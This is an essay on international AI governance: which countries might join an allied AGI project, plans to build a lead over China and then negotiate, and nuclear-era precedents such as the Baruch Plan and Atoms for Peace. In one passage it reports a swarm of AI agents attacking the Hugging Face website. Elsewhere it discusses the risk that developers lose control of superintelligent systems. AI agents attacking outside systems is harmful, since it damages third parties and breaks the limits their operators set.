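The Pax Silica declaration was easy to join. Mondaq's *A Pax Silica Cheat Sheet For Business Cocktails And Other Occasions* notes that it does not appear to bind its signatories as a treaty would. Signing it does not commit a government to stop training models or to let foreigners inspect its data centres, so a long list of signatories is weak evidence that they would trust each other with AGI.

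On 15 November 2026 a smaller group went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration, whose text appears in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). Five of the ten signatories are on MacAskill's list of founders (the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Japan and South Korea). The other five are India, Israel, Singapore, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. All ten agreed to treat protecting sensitive technologies, including knowledge as well as goods and software, as a shared task, and to set up working groups. This is closer to what an AGI project would need, although it involves no joint development. Germany and the Netherlands have joined Pax Silica but did not sign this declaration, and two of the governments that did are absolute or near-absolute monarchies. If the United States chose partners for an AGI project the same way, it might not form a coalition of democracies.

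### Taiwan

Taiwan is a democracy and makes most of the world's most advanced chips, so it has a stronger claim to membership than most of the countries MacAskill proposes as founders. But Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China and objects when international bodies treat it as a state. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to avoid putting China off, but his draft treaty would let it apply later as "Chinese Taipei", the name it uses at the Olympics.

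The World Trade Organization set a precedent for admitting both China and Taiwan. China joined in December 2001, and Taiwan followed three weeks later as a "separate customs territory", which did not require anyone to recognise it as a country. Both benefited from access to the other members' markets. An AGI project could use a similar formula, but it would be harder to agree on, because a seat with a say over superintelligence would matter far more to Taiwan's future than a seat in a trade body.

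Pax Silica has avoided the question by letting Taiwan take part without signing. The State Department left Taiwan off the participant list it published before the first summit, but Helberg said afterwards that Taiwan "was at the table", Focus Taiwan reported. In January 2026 American and Taiwanese representatives signed a separate statement endorsing the declaration's principles, according to the Taipei Times (2026). A deputy minister represented Taiwan at the June summit, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. urges trusted partners to safeguard AI technologies at summit* (2026). The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* says American officials have hinted that Taiwan might sign one day.

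This arrangement suits a coalition that mainly wants Taiwan's chips, but an AGI project would need more from Taiwan. MacAskill wants the project to have priority access to the output of TSMC, Taiwan's leading chipmaker, to persuade the company to expand, and to have suppliers refuse sales to countries that break the rules. Taiwan would be helping to enforce a blockade against its most dangerous neighbour, without a founder's vote on when to impose or lift it. Its leaders might also fear that the founders would offer China further concessions at Taiwan's expense. They could reasonably ask for security guarantees in return, which would defeat the purpose of leaving Taiwan out.

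MacAskill does not estimate how much leaving Taiwan out of the founding group would improve the chance of China joining. It might remove one obstacle, but China might still not join because it would have much larger reasons to hesitate, above all the demand that it give up its own frontier training.

### India and the Gulf states

Adding India would roughly triple the population of MacAskill's founding group, to about 2.2 billion people, more than a quarter of the world. No other new member would do as much to answer the complaint that the group is unrepresentative. India also has many engineers, but it has no frontier AI company and does not make the most advanced chips. It also buys weapons from Russia, so the founders might worry that the group's know-how would end up there.

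American policy on India has changed quickly. India was in the Diffusion Rule's middle tier, and Asia Times described it as "notably excluded" from Pax Silica at the launch in December 2025. It had joined by June 2026, and in November it was one of the ten countries to sign the San Francisco Declaration, according to Daily Excelsior's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Safeguard AI Supply Chains*. India's government, economy and arms suppliers had hardly changed in those 11 months. A project that needed its members to commit for decades would benefit from a more durable basis for choosing them.

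The Gulf states are attractive for different reasons. Computer Weekly's *UAE signs Pax Silica declaration to advance AI-era security* credits the United Arab Emirates with plentiful energy, money to invest and large data centres. A coalition short of electricity could build there sooner than in many democracies. But a data centre that runs a model has to hold its weights in some form, and the host government would have physical control over those machines. The region is also exposed to attack. During the Iran war, ships stopped passing through the Strait of Hormuz for several weeks, The National reports, and Helberg himself warned that infrastructure such as cables and ports could become a battlefield.

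MacAskill's plan would let companies buy non-voting shares in the project. As a compromise, the founders could offer the same terms to the wealth funds of undemocratic governments. A Gulf monarchy would then earn a return without holding the AI's weights or helping to decide what the AI should value. But Gulf governments have invested in AI partly to gain influence, so the monarchy might refuse and invest in an American company or in China instead.

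### A coalition without the United States

American membership would give a coalition most of the world's compute, but also a member strong enough to ignore the others. MacAskill suggests emergency switches that leaders of all the founding countries could use to shut down the data centres, mainly to stop the United States from taking them over once the project had built AGI. He would also like the other democracies to form a group before they approach Washington, so they can bargain for real checks on American power.

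*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) goes further and proposes a project without the United States or China. It calls the potential members "bridge powers", meaning countries that have considerable talent, data and compute but could not stay at the frontier alone. It does not name them. It argues that such countries face a choice between dependency and weakness. If they rely on American or Chinese AI, the supplier can raise the price, copy their data or cut them off. If they use less AI to avoid this, their economies and armed forces may fall behind.

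Pooling helps because a developer pays for training once, however many people use the model. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a summary of the proposal on an OECD website, compares training to writing a book and everyday use to printing copies. Several governments could share the cost of training, then each run the model themselves.

Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the cost of the largest training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and the cost of the largest chip cluster from $3 billion to $20.6 billion. They point to more than €20 billion in EU commitments, including five planned "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 specialised chips each. They also note that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That figure may overstate the talent available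 to a coalition, since it includes people who left those countries for American laboratories and may not want to go back.

The bridge powers would start far behind the United States and China in computing power. In October 2025 the G7 countries other than the United States had computing power equal to about 79,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, roughly a third of China's total and 7% of America's. Abecassis and colleagues accept that bridge powers cannot match American spending soon, but hope that better methods and a focus on reliability will partly make up the difference.

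Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, takes the same idea and asks what it would really cost. Anton Leicht, an AI policy researcher, wrote the essay after the US government had used export controls to shut down Fable 5, then the leading AI model, over a domestic concern about cybersecurity. Allied countries lost access too, apparently without anyone in Washington having given them much thought. He estimates that a serious attempt to reach the frontier would cost about $500 billion over four years:

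| Item | Cost in billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips and the data centres for them | 275–300 |
| Payments and subsidies to keep voters and industries on side | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
| Renting compute until the new data centres open | 25 |
| Electricity supply | 13 |
| Access to foreign AI agents for research and coding | 3 |

Leicht warns that his figures for chips and data centres could be far off, but they help explain why the Blueprint seems so much cheaper. As stated in its notes, its projections cover one training run and one cluster, while a frontier developer must also keep paying for failed experiments, new models and replacement chips. The total would be about $125 billion a year, or roughly 0.5% of the combined output of the EU, Canada and Australia, the members Leicht thinks most likely to join at short notice. He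 doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, because they depend on American security guarantees and the United States could offer each a better deal separately.

The largest obstacle may be that both proposals rely on American chips, so the United States could stop the project by refusing to sell them. Leicht suggests that members threaten in return to withhold Dutch chipmaking machines and raw materials, hoping Nvidia would then lobby for them. He calls this a highly risky bet, because it would use up the members' best bargaining power just to keep the project alive. Members might also give up as AI became unpopular at home. To prevent this, Leicht would have them commit most of their money and infrastructure at the start, in a form they could not take back.

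The two proposals differ on whether a partial success would be worthwhile. Abecassis and colleagues say that even a project that failed to reach the frontier would leave its members with skilled researchers, data and better public services. Leicht thinks these benefits would not justify the investment. He argues that if the United States withholds its best models, a second-rate one will not protect anybody, and if it does not, importing American models is cheaper. He overlooks the possibility that the United States cuts off a country for only a few months during a dispute. A model a year out of date could keep that country's hospitals and ministries working, which might justify a modest project, though not one costing $500 billion.

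Leicht ends by predicting that none of this will happen, because cautious governments will not risk their finances on a technology they still consider speculative. Pax Silica partly supports his view. The EU and Australia have signed its declaration and Canada is an observer, so the three founders he considers most likely have all moved closer to the United States since the Blueprint appeared. He acknowledges that another shutdown like Fable 5's could change their minds.

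If the bridge powers went ahead, they would add another developer to the race, which makes disaster more likely in Armstrong and colleagues' model. The project would do less harm if its members were willing to merge it into a larger one in exchange for real checks on American control, as MacAskill imagines. But the United States would have little reason to accept those checks unless the project looked likely to succeed, and by then its members might prefer to keep it.

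## Building an allied lead first and negotiating afterwards

Some advocates of an allied coalition want the United States and its allies to get well ahead of China and then offer it a deal. The allies would pool their money, chips and researchers, and widen their lead by building faster and denying China advanced chips. They would then offer China some of the benefits of AGI, and promise not to use AGI against it, if it stopped trying to build AGI itself.

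Building a lead before negotiating makes sense if Chinese leaders would refuse restraint today because they think they can still win. A long lead would also help if the talks failed, since the allies could use part of it for safety work. But the lead could convince China that the allies were about to dominate it.

### Plans from Aschenbrenner, Amodei and Belfield

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a long essay, *Situational Awareness*. He expected the US government to take over AGI development by 2028 and wanted it to bring in close allies such as Britain. He warned that the "torch of liberty will not survive Xi getting AGI first" (quoted in Brakel 2024, *Panda vs. Eagle*). In his plan, the United States would offer China a deal once it was clear that America would win. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share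 the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, while China would accept limits on its own AI. Aschenbrenner thought Chinese leaders would have no better choice by then, and he hoped the offer would prevent a last-minute attack.

Four months later Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed an "entente" in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, build powerful AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority and share AI's benefits with countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy. Amodei hoped that more and more countries would accept this offer, until the remaining adversaries were so isolated that they were better off accepting it too. China would find it especially hard to support the promotion of democracy, because that threatens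 the Communist Party's rule even if the coalition never attacks China.

Haydn Belfield's allied partnership is the most cautious of these plans and the most detailed. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, would build it in five phases:

| Phase | What the partnership would do |
|---|---|
| 1. Agreement on a pilot | Settle the structure, funding, private partners and sites, and order the next generation of chips in advance |
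| 2. Pilot project | Build a computing cluster, train a frontier model with thorough testing, and give members access |
| 3. Gradual growth | Build a larger cluster and train a new model every one or two years, if the previous stage went well |
| 4. Merger | Absorb the remaining company and national projects by getting the newest chips first, and perhaps exclusively |
| 5. Agreements with adversaries | Open the project to monitoring, and perhaps inspection, so that outsiders can check it does not threaten them |

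The data centres would be in the United States, and American security agencies would protect them. Belfield expects the US government to make the final decisions after consulting its partners, who could withdraw if they objected strongly enough.

In the last phase, China would receive evidence about the project but would not join it. Belfield thinks including an adversary would carry an unacceptable risk of espionage and theft. He argues that a state that cannot win the race has three options: accept American hegemony, reach an agreement, or threaten the United States with measures that could escalate to an attack. He expects the partnership to make an agreement more attractive, because it would be hard to persuade several governments and companies to join a secret plan for a surprise attack. The partners would also have to tell each other when a training run would start, how long it would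 last and how much compute it would use. They could pass some of this on to China, along with edited versions of their risk assessments.

That would help China judge what the project was doing, but it would reassure China much less about what the United States would do with the result. Belfield accepts that adversaries could still feel threatened. The partnership also has no technical reason to wait until phase five to share this evidence, since it could send China an edited risk assessment before the pilot's first training run. If China received nothing until the partnership had built several clusters and absorbed its competitors, it would watch the lead grow for years without the reassurance Belfield has in mind.

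### What Amodei says now

Amodei has since become much more worried about how fast AI is advancing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that AI was increasingly accelerating its own development. He also pointed to a recent incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. He proposed putting independent evaluators inside AI companies, having companies in democracies agree on limits to the pace of progress, and trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He thought an extra year or two before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the danger.

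But Amodei would not let the United States fall behind to gain that time. *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026), a critical commentary, quotes his rule that any slowdown should be "limited by the lead" over authoritarian regimes. If American companies slowed by more than that, he argued, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead. He also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026).

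Amodei (2026) held to this position in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls, and he still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. Amodei also supports three bills on chips and AI exports, according to the blogger thezvi in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

In the 2026 essays, Amodei still wants a lead but would use it differently. In 2024 he wanted the coalition to build quickly. Early in 2025, his *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* called export controls even more important after the Chinese company DeepSeek had come close to American performance in some respects. He now wants to use some of the lead for safety. He also says his steps need not happen strictly in order, so talks with China could start before the democracies had agreed among themselves. But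 he has not offered China a part in developing AGI, and the coordination he proposes would leave China behind.

China's public response was hostile. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that fearmongering and confrontation would disrupt the global governance of AI, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The state newspaper Global Times called the September essay a "Cold War playbook" and argued that excluding China would itself raise the risk of losing control of AI, as The Standard's *China state newspaper blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* reported. These statements don't reveal what Chinese officials would accept in private, but they suggest that an offer of cooperation is hard to accept when it comes with a request to cut off China's supply of chips. A freelance policy adviser's letter in The Straits Times, *Anthropic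 CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), makes a similar point. It cites a study which found that negative descriptions of an adversary make the public less willing to cooperate with it, although the study did not test political leaders.

### How much time the lead would buy

Estimates from 2026 by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, put China about four to seven months behind the United States. They use different measures, with Epoch AI combining scores on many tests into one index and measuring how long Chinese models take to match earlier American scores. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has put the gap at about six months, according to eWeek's *Anthropic CEO*, but this is his opinion rather than a measurement.

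The table assumes that American developers stop or slow down while Chinese developers continue at their usual pace.

| Lead at the start | After a three-month pause | After a one-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1 month ahead (75% of the lead used) | 8 months behind |
| 6 months | 3 months ahead (50% used) | 6 months behind |
| 7 months | 4 months ahead (43% used) | 5 months behind |

Amodei wants an extra year or two, but he would limit the slowdown to the length of the lead, which on these estimates is seven months at most. To gain the rest of that time, the allies would have to widen the lead a great deal or persuade China to slow down too. Even partial cooperation would help. If Chinese developers worked at half their usual pace during a three-month American pause, the pause would use up only a month and a half of the lead.

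The true lead could be longer or shorter than these estimates. American companies have unreleased models that outsiders cannot test, and Chinese developers may have some too. Bauschard (2026) points out in *The Race to What?* that one country can lead in frontier models while the other leads in robotics or manufacturing. An American pause might also slow China down. KPBS reports that in September three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of using distillation to extract capabilities from American models, which China's commerce ministry denied. If Chinese developers do depend heavily on copying American models, a pause would leave them less to copy, and the lead would shrink more slowly than the table suggests.

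Pooling allied compute would not widen the lead much, since the other G7 countries' total in 2025 was about 7% of America's. The compute used to train leading models has recently grown at least fourfold a year, so an extra 7% equals less than three weeks of growth. The allies would contribute mainly by withholding chips and chipmaking machines from China, which would slow China down without speeding up the coalition. Anthropic similarly argues that democracies already have a large advantage in compute and mostly need to avoid squandering it.

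In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend extending the American lead to gain time for managing risks and to strengthen the US position in international negotiations. They also want governments to develop ways of verifying agreements between states that do not trust each other. If the lead is only a few months, this work is urgent, because negotiators could not rely on inspections until inspectors had working tools.

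### Why China might not believe the offer

In 1995 James Fearon described the commitment problem. Two states may both prefer a deal to a conflict, but if one is growing much stronger, it cannot credibly promise to keep to the deal later. The weaker state may then resist while it still can.

Suppose the United States and China are dividing something worth 100 a year for ten years. If China resists at once, it secures 40 a year, the United States gets 50, and the conflict wastes the other 10. A deal that gave China 45 and the United States 55 would be better for both. But if the American lead grew so much in the first year that China could then secure only 10 a year by resisting, the United States could cut China's share to 10. Over the decade China would receive 45 + (9 × 10) = 135, compared with 400 if it had resisted at the start. Even if the United States gave China the entire 100 in the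 first year, China would end up with only 190.

China could resist by starting a crash programme, moving against Taiwan, or sabotaging the allied project. Bauschard warns that Chinese leaders could see an overwhelming American lead as a sign that they are running out of time to act.

Aschenbrenner's timing makes the problem worse, because the United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs when it had the least need to keep its word. China might by then be too weak to refuse if the lead had grown suddenly and in secret, but Chinese leaders who could see it coming would have reason to act earlier.

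If the allies made the offer now, China would have more reason to believe it, because China could resume racing if they broke their word. But the allies would have less to bargain with. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. It proposes that the United States use the threat of throttling China's AI to get an agreement that binds both sides. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, wanted American officials to raise pacing at the September 2026 dialogue without waiting for a larger lead. It did not expect a treaty but thought it would be foolish not to test whether China was interested.

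The allies could also make their promises more credible by giving up some freedom of action before they pulled ahead. For example, they might adopt MacAskill's emergency switches for the data centres, or build the larger clusters only after inspectors were in place. These measures would make it harder for the United States to exploit its lead, so China might value them and Washington might refuse them.

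### Tegmark's "entente delusion"

The physicist Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, rejected this strategy in *The Hopium Wars: the AGI Entente Delusion*, his October 2024 reply to Amodei. He argued that nobody knows how to control AI that is much smarter than people, and that developers are making AI more capable faster than they are learning to control it. He concluded that whichever country wins the race will lose control of the winning system. He called this a suicide race, and argued that an attempt by democracies to win it would also encourage China to compete.

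He does not think the alternative has to begin with trust between the two governments. Each could forbid uncontrollable AGI at home for its own protection, since neither the Chinese Communist Party nor American politicians want to lose power to a machine built by one of their own companies. Both could keep developing narrower AI tools that people can control. Once both had forbidden uncontrollable AGI, they would share an interest in stopping everyone else from building it.

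Amodei replies in Part 2 that careful developers can make the risks very small, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. The blogger thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes this, or how he would discover in time that he was wrong. Aschenbrenner is more open about the difficulty. Brakel, who works for Tegmark's institute, quotes him calling the control of much smarter systems "an unsolved technical problem". But Aschenbrenner wants a longer lead for this reason, since a developer with a rival close behind can't stop to work on the problem without risking being overtaken.

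Another reply is that the two governments may judge the danger differently. If American leaders were convinced that AGI was uncontrollable and Chinese leaders were not, an American ban would leave China free to build it. Tegmark expects self-interest to lead both governments to the same conclusion once they understand the evidence. But they may not understand it in time, and officials who hear conflicting advice from their own scientists may keep hoping that AGI can be controlled.

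Bauschard also says Amodei is inconsistent to warn that AI could escape human control while assuming it would obey the Chinese government. This is not quite fair, because in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei says Chinese projects would run the same risk of losing control, and could dominate democracies militarily if they kept control.

Which side is right depends largely on how hard the control problem is. If a few months of extra work would solve it, even the present lead could be very valuable. If solving it would take decades, the allies could not plausibly build a long enough lead, and they would need China to stop as well.

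### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons and offered to give it up. Bernard Baruch, President Truman's representative, presented the plan to a United Nations commission in June. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy, including the uranium mines. It could inspect any country, and the permanent members of the Security Council could not use their vetoes to protect a violator. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only after the control system was working.

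Five days later the Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Governments would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing stocks, all of them American, then work out the controls. The commission approved Baruch's plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further without Soviet agreement, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

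The order of the steps illustrates Fearon's problem. The Soviet Union would have opened its mines and laboratories to foreign inspectors while the United States still had its bombs. If Washington had then changed its mind, Moscow would have lost its secrecy and delayed its own programme for nothing. Either way, American scientists would still have known how to build the bomb.

Historians disagree about whether a better offer would have succeeded. David Holloway, who wrote a history of the Soviet bomb, thinks Stalin was determined to have one. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. Barton Bernstein blames both governments, arguing that neither would take the risks the other required. Others put more blame on Baruch, believing his terms, especially on the veto, made Soviet refusal almost certain. Dean Acheson, whose committee had prepared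 an earlier version of the plan, had opposed Baruch's change to the veto terms.

The monopoly was also shorter than American officials expected. Less than two months before the Soviet test, the CIA thought the most likely date for a first Soviet bomb was the middle of 1953. A government that had planned to negotiate from strength in 1952 would have been three years too late. An allied coalition could also overestimate how long its lead over China would last, particularly if Chinese developers kept their best models secret.

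The United States did not attack the Soviet Union during its four-year nuclear monopoly, but this is limited evidence that a leading power can be trusted. Stalin did not rely on American restraint. He also had less to fear than China might from an allied lead in AGI, because the United States had only about nine bombs in mid-1946, too few to be sure of defeating the Soviet Union.

### NATO's decision of 1979

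NATO had more success with a plan that combined new weapons with an offer to talk. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union was deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile that could reach all of Western Europe. In December 1979 NATO decided to station 572 American missiles in Europe starting in 1983, and offered to negotiate limits on such missiles for both sides.

Talks began in 1981. Soviet negotiators walked out when the first American missiles arrived in November 1983, but the two governments resumed talks in 1985. In December 1987 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty that banned all of both countries' land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed almost 2,700 missiles by 1991 and inspected each other's sites.

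Supporters of the deployment say it forced the Soviet Union to bargain. The political scientist Thomas Risse-Kappen argued in 1991 that this explains too little, and gave much of the credit to Gorbachev's new ideas about security. Gorbachev's predecessors faced the same missiles and refused to sign, which partly supports Risse-Kappen's view. However, Gorbachev might have had less reason to give up the SS-20s if NATO had had nothing to trade for them. Historians also disagree about how dangerous this period was. Some think a NATO exercise in November 1983 made Soviet leaders fear a real nuclear attack, while others find little evidence that they came close to acting on that fear.

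The treaty is weaker evidence for building a lead first than it may seem. NATO was responding to Soviet missiles already in place, and it offered talks nearly four years before its own missiles arrived. Both sides also kept thousands of long-range nuclear weapons, so neither had to fear domination by the other once the missiles were gone. An AI coalition could not destroy what its researchers had learned, as soldiers destroyed missiles in front of inspectors, so it would have to trade something else, such as access to chips or a promise not to train the next model.

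NATO also had eight years between its decision and the treaty, while the American lead over China is probably less than eight months.

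## Keeping development exclusive and sharing the benefits: the Atoms for Peace model

A coalition that kept AGI development to itself could share the results with countries that promised not to build AGI and let inspectors check that they hadn't. Nuclear technology offers a precedent. A few states keep nuclear weapons, while the others can get help with reactors, medicine and research if they accept inspection. Most countries have kept this bargain, but India used help meant for civilian use to build a bomb.

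### From a speech to a treaty

By 1953 the Baruch Plan had failed and the Soviet Union had its own bomb. In *Atoms for Peace*, a speech to the United Nations that December, Eisenhower (1953) admitted that the American monopoly was over and that nuclear knowledge would eventually reach other countries, possibly all of them. He proposed that the governments most involved, including the Soviet Union, give some of their uranium and other nuclear material to an international agency, which would guard it and supply it for electricity, farming and medicine. Contributions could start small, and governments would not have to agree on a worldwide inspection system first.

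In 1954 Congress rewrote the 1946 law that had ended nuclear cooperation with Britain. The new law let the US government share civilian nuclear technology with countries that promised not to use it for weapons. The United States signed its first agreement under the new law with Turkey in 1955, and dozens of others followed. Under these agreements, countries could get research reactors, fuel and training for their scientists.

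Soviet leaders at first wanted a ban on nuclear weapons before any such scheme. They later changed their minds and helped negotiate the rules of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and the Soviet Union was a founding member when the agency began work in 1957. The IAEA never became the large fuel bank Eisenhower imagined, because suppliers preferred to deal directly with customers. Instead, it mainly carried out inspections and gave technical help.

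The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, turned the bargain into general rules. It allows only the five countries that tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 to keep such weapons: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. The other members agree not to have them and accept inspections. In exchange, they have a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate towards disarmament.

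Soviet membership shows that rivals can run such a system together, but the Soviet Union already had the bomb when it joined and intended to keep it. The two superpowers cooperated to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons while continuing their own arms race. The American stockpile grew from about 1,200 warheads in 1953 to more than 31,000 in 1967. Their cooperation is a better precedent for the United States and China jointly limiting everyone else's AI than for either of them giving up its own. Even that cooperation may not last. The Quincy Institute, an American foreign policy think tank, credits superpower cooperation with decades of progress against the spread of nuclear weapons but thinks it has faltered in recent years.

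### India's reactor and the tighter rules

In 1956 Canada agreed to provide India with a research reactor, later known as CIRUS, and the United States supplied the heavy water it needed to run. India promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, but neither supplier obtained the right to inspect it. A working reactor turns some of its uranium into plutonium, which can fuel a bomb once chemists separate it. India finished a plant to separate plutonium in 1964, with American training and equipment from the United States and Europe, according to *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, a 2008 dissertation by the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann.

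In May 1974 India exploded a device made with plutonium from CIRUS. It called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion" and claimed to have kept its promise.

Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and the main suppliers, including the Soviet Union, began meeting to agree on common export rules and became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 1978, the United States decided to export nuclear technology only to countries that accepted inspection of all their nuclear sites, including those built without American help (Miller 2017, *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*). The group adopted the same condition in 1992. These measures could not take back what India already had, and India tested more weapons in 1998.

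Inspectors also can't stop a country from getting close to a bomb. The main danger comes from making and processing reactor fuel, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Nuclear Proliferation Risks in Nuclear Energy Programs* (2018). A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can enrich it further for weapons. Most power stations need uranium enriched to no more than 5%, while a bomb normally needs about 90%. Iran reached 60%, and Levite and Dalton quote a former US energy secretary who called it a "threshold state" because it could build a weapon quickly if it chose to. Israel and the United States attacked Iran in June 2025 to keep it from going further, as a report from Harvard's Belfer Center describes. A country with enough chips and skilled engineers could similarly obey a limit on AI training while staying ready to break it.

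### Did civilian help spread the bomb?

Political scientists disagree about whether India was typical. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) examined more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries that received help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to build a bomb, especially if they faced security threats. Even training scientists or supplying a research reactor raised the risk, and he concluded that no nuclear assistance is "proliferation-proof".

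Fuhrmann's dissertation contains an earlier version of the analysis. It estimates the risk that a country that has not yet started a weapons programme will do so in a given year, taking account of wealth, industry, rivalries and other factors. Each additional agreement raised that risk by 11%, and the risk of acquiring a bomb by 12%. Having an enduring rival raised the risk of starting a programme far more, by 868%.

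These effects accumulate, because countries often sign many agreements. Argentina had 15 in 1968 and 23 in 1978, when it began its programme. The dissertation puts the resulting increase in risk at 88%, apparently by adding eight increases of 11%, but in this kind of model the increases compound to about 130%. The initial risk is low, however. If a country had a 0.2% chance of starting a programme in a given year, eight more agreements would raise it to just under 0.5%.

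Miller looked at power reactors instead of agreements. He compared countries with and without them in each year from 1954 to 2000:

| | Without | With |
|---|---|---|
| Annual chance of starting a weapons programme, counting only operating power reactors | 0.25% | 0.17% |
| The same, also counting power reactors under construction | 0.20% | 0.51% |

The 0.51% represents only four weapons programmes. When Miller took wealth and industrial capacity into account, countries with reactors built or under construction had 40% higher odds of starting a weapons programme, a difference that could easily be due to chance. He ran nine versions of the analysis, and seven pointed towards a lower risk, but none of the nine results was statistically significant. Countries that wanted a bomb succeeded about as often with a nuclear energy programme (four of nine) as without one (three of eight).

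He acknowledges that weapons programmes are too rare for his tests to detect a modest effect. His results are good evidence that nuclear power does not usually lead to the bomb, but they do not rule out a smaller increase in the risk.

Miller's explanation is that an energy programme makes a country easier to watch and punish. American intelligence agencies underestimated weapons programmes in 15% of their assessments of countries with power reactors built or under construction, compared with 52% for other countries. They overestimated them in 48% of assessments of countries with such reactors, compared with 15% for the others. Countries seeking weapons faced American sanctions in 29% of the years in which they had such reactors and 9% of the years in which they did not.

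The two studies disagree partly because they measure different kinds of help. Fuhrmann includes training and research reactors such as CIRUS, which Miller leaves out. Many countries also signed nuclear power agreements but never started building a power station. And governments that already want a bomb may seek more agreements, which would make the help look more dangerous than it was. However, a study by Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow, described in Gartzke and Kroenig (2014), found that the IAEA's own technical assistance made the spread of weapons more likely.

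Both findings could be right. Scientists keep their training whatever happens later, but a power station needs regular deliveries of fuel, which a country risks losing if it builds a bomb. The founders of an AGI project would therefore be safer offering benefits that they had to keep supplying than benefits that let outsiders train their own models.

### Chips for Peace

O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, adapts the bargain to AI. Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who used to work at OpenAI, proposes an agreement led by the United States and its democratic allies, with three commitments:

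- Members would regulate frontier AI at home, using common safety standards aimed at preventing catastrophes.
- The countries that gain most from AI would share the benefits, especially with poorer members.
- Members would work together to keep dangerous AI away from non-members by controlling exports of chips, access to large data centres and the weights of high-risk models.

Each commitment supports the others. The benefits compensate countries for the cost of regulation, while the export controls stop outsiders from undercutting members that follow the rules. An international body would set the standards, and national governments would enforce them. The body's experts would inspect members, who would also assess each other. A country that broke the rules could lose its membership and, with it, access to advanced chips and models.

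Under O'Keefe's plan, private companies would continue to develop frontier AI in any member country that regulated them properly. He does not propose a joint AGI project. He thinks the plan works best when private companies develop the AI, because governments may be less strict with AI they build themselves. A joint AGI project would have this problem. Its founders would be asking other countries to accept inspection while developing the most dangerous systems themselves, much as the five nuclear powers do. Outsiders could reasonably ask to inspect the project too.

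He also points out that chips have far more harmless uses than weapons-grade uranium. A government can ban nearly all private use of such uranium at little cost to its economy, but a country that cannot get chips loses much of what AI could do for its hospitals, schools and companies. Refusing to supply chips is therefore a harsher penalty than refusing to supply uranium. Inspectors would also have much more ordinary activity to sort through.

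### What a project could share

The founders could share money with outsiders, let them use the project's models, sell them chips or publish the models' weights. The table compares these benefits, assuming that the models are AGI.

| Benefit | Value to the recipient | Danger if misused | Can the founders withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A share of revenue | Useful for anything, but small unless AGI earns enormous sums | Low, though a government could spend it on weapons or its own AI | They can stop future payments |
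| Use of a model over a network | High, even for a country with few data centres | High, but the founders can monitor use and refuse requests | Yes, within minutes |
| Chips | High for a country with enough electricity and engineers | High in large numbers, since they can train models as well as run them | They can stop supplying new ones, while the old ones keep working for years |
| Open weights | High for a country with the chips to run the model | Very high, because users can remove the safeguards and nobody can monitor them | No |

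Revenue is the safest of these, but it would have to be enormous to matter much. If the project earned $1 trillion a year and gave a tenth of it to the roughly 7.5 billion people outside Forethought's nine proposed founding countries, each person would get about $13. Paying each of them $500 would take $3.75 trillion a year, which is plausible only if AGI transforms the economy.

Access over a network offers more, because a country could use an AGI to design medicines or run public services without training its own. But the founders would have to decide which requests to refuse. A request to find weaknesses in software could come from a bank checking its own systems or from an army planning an attack.

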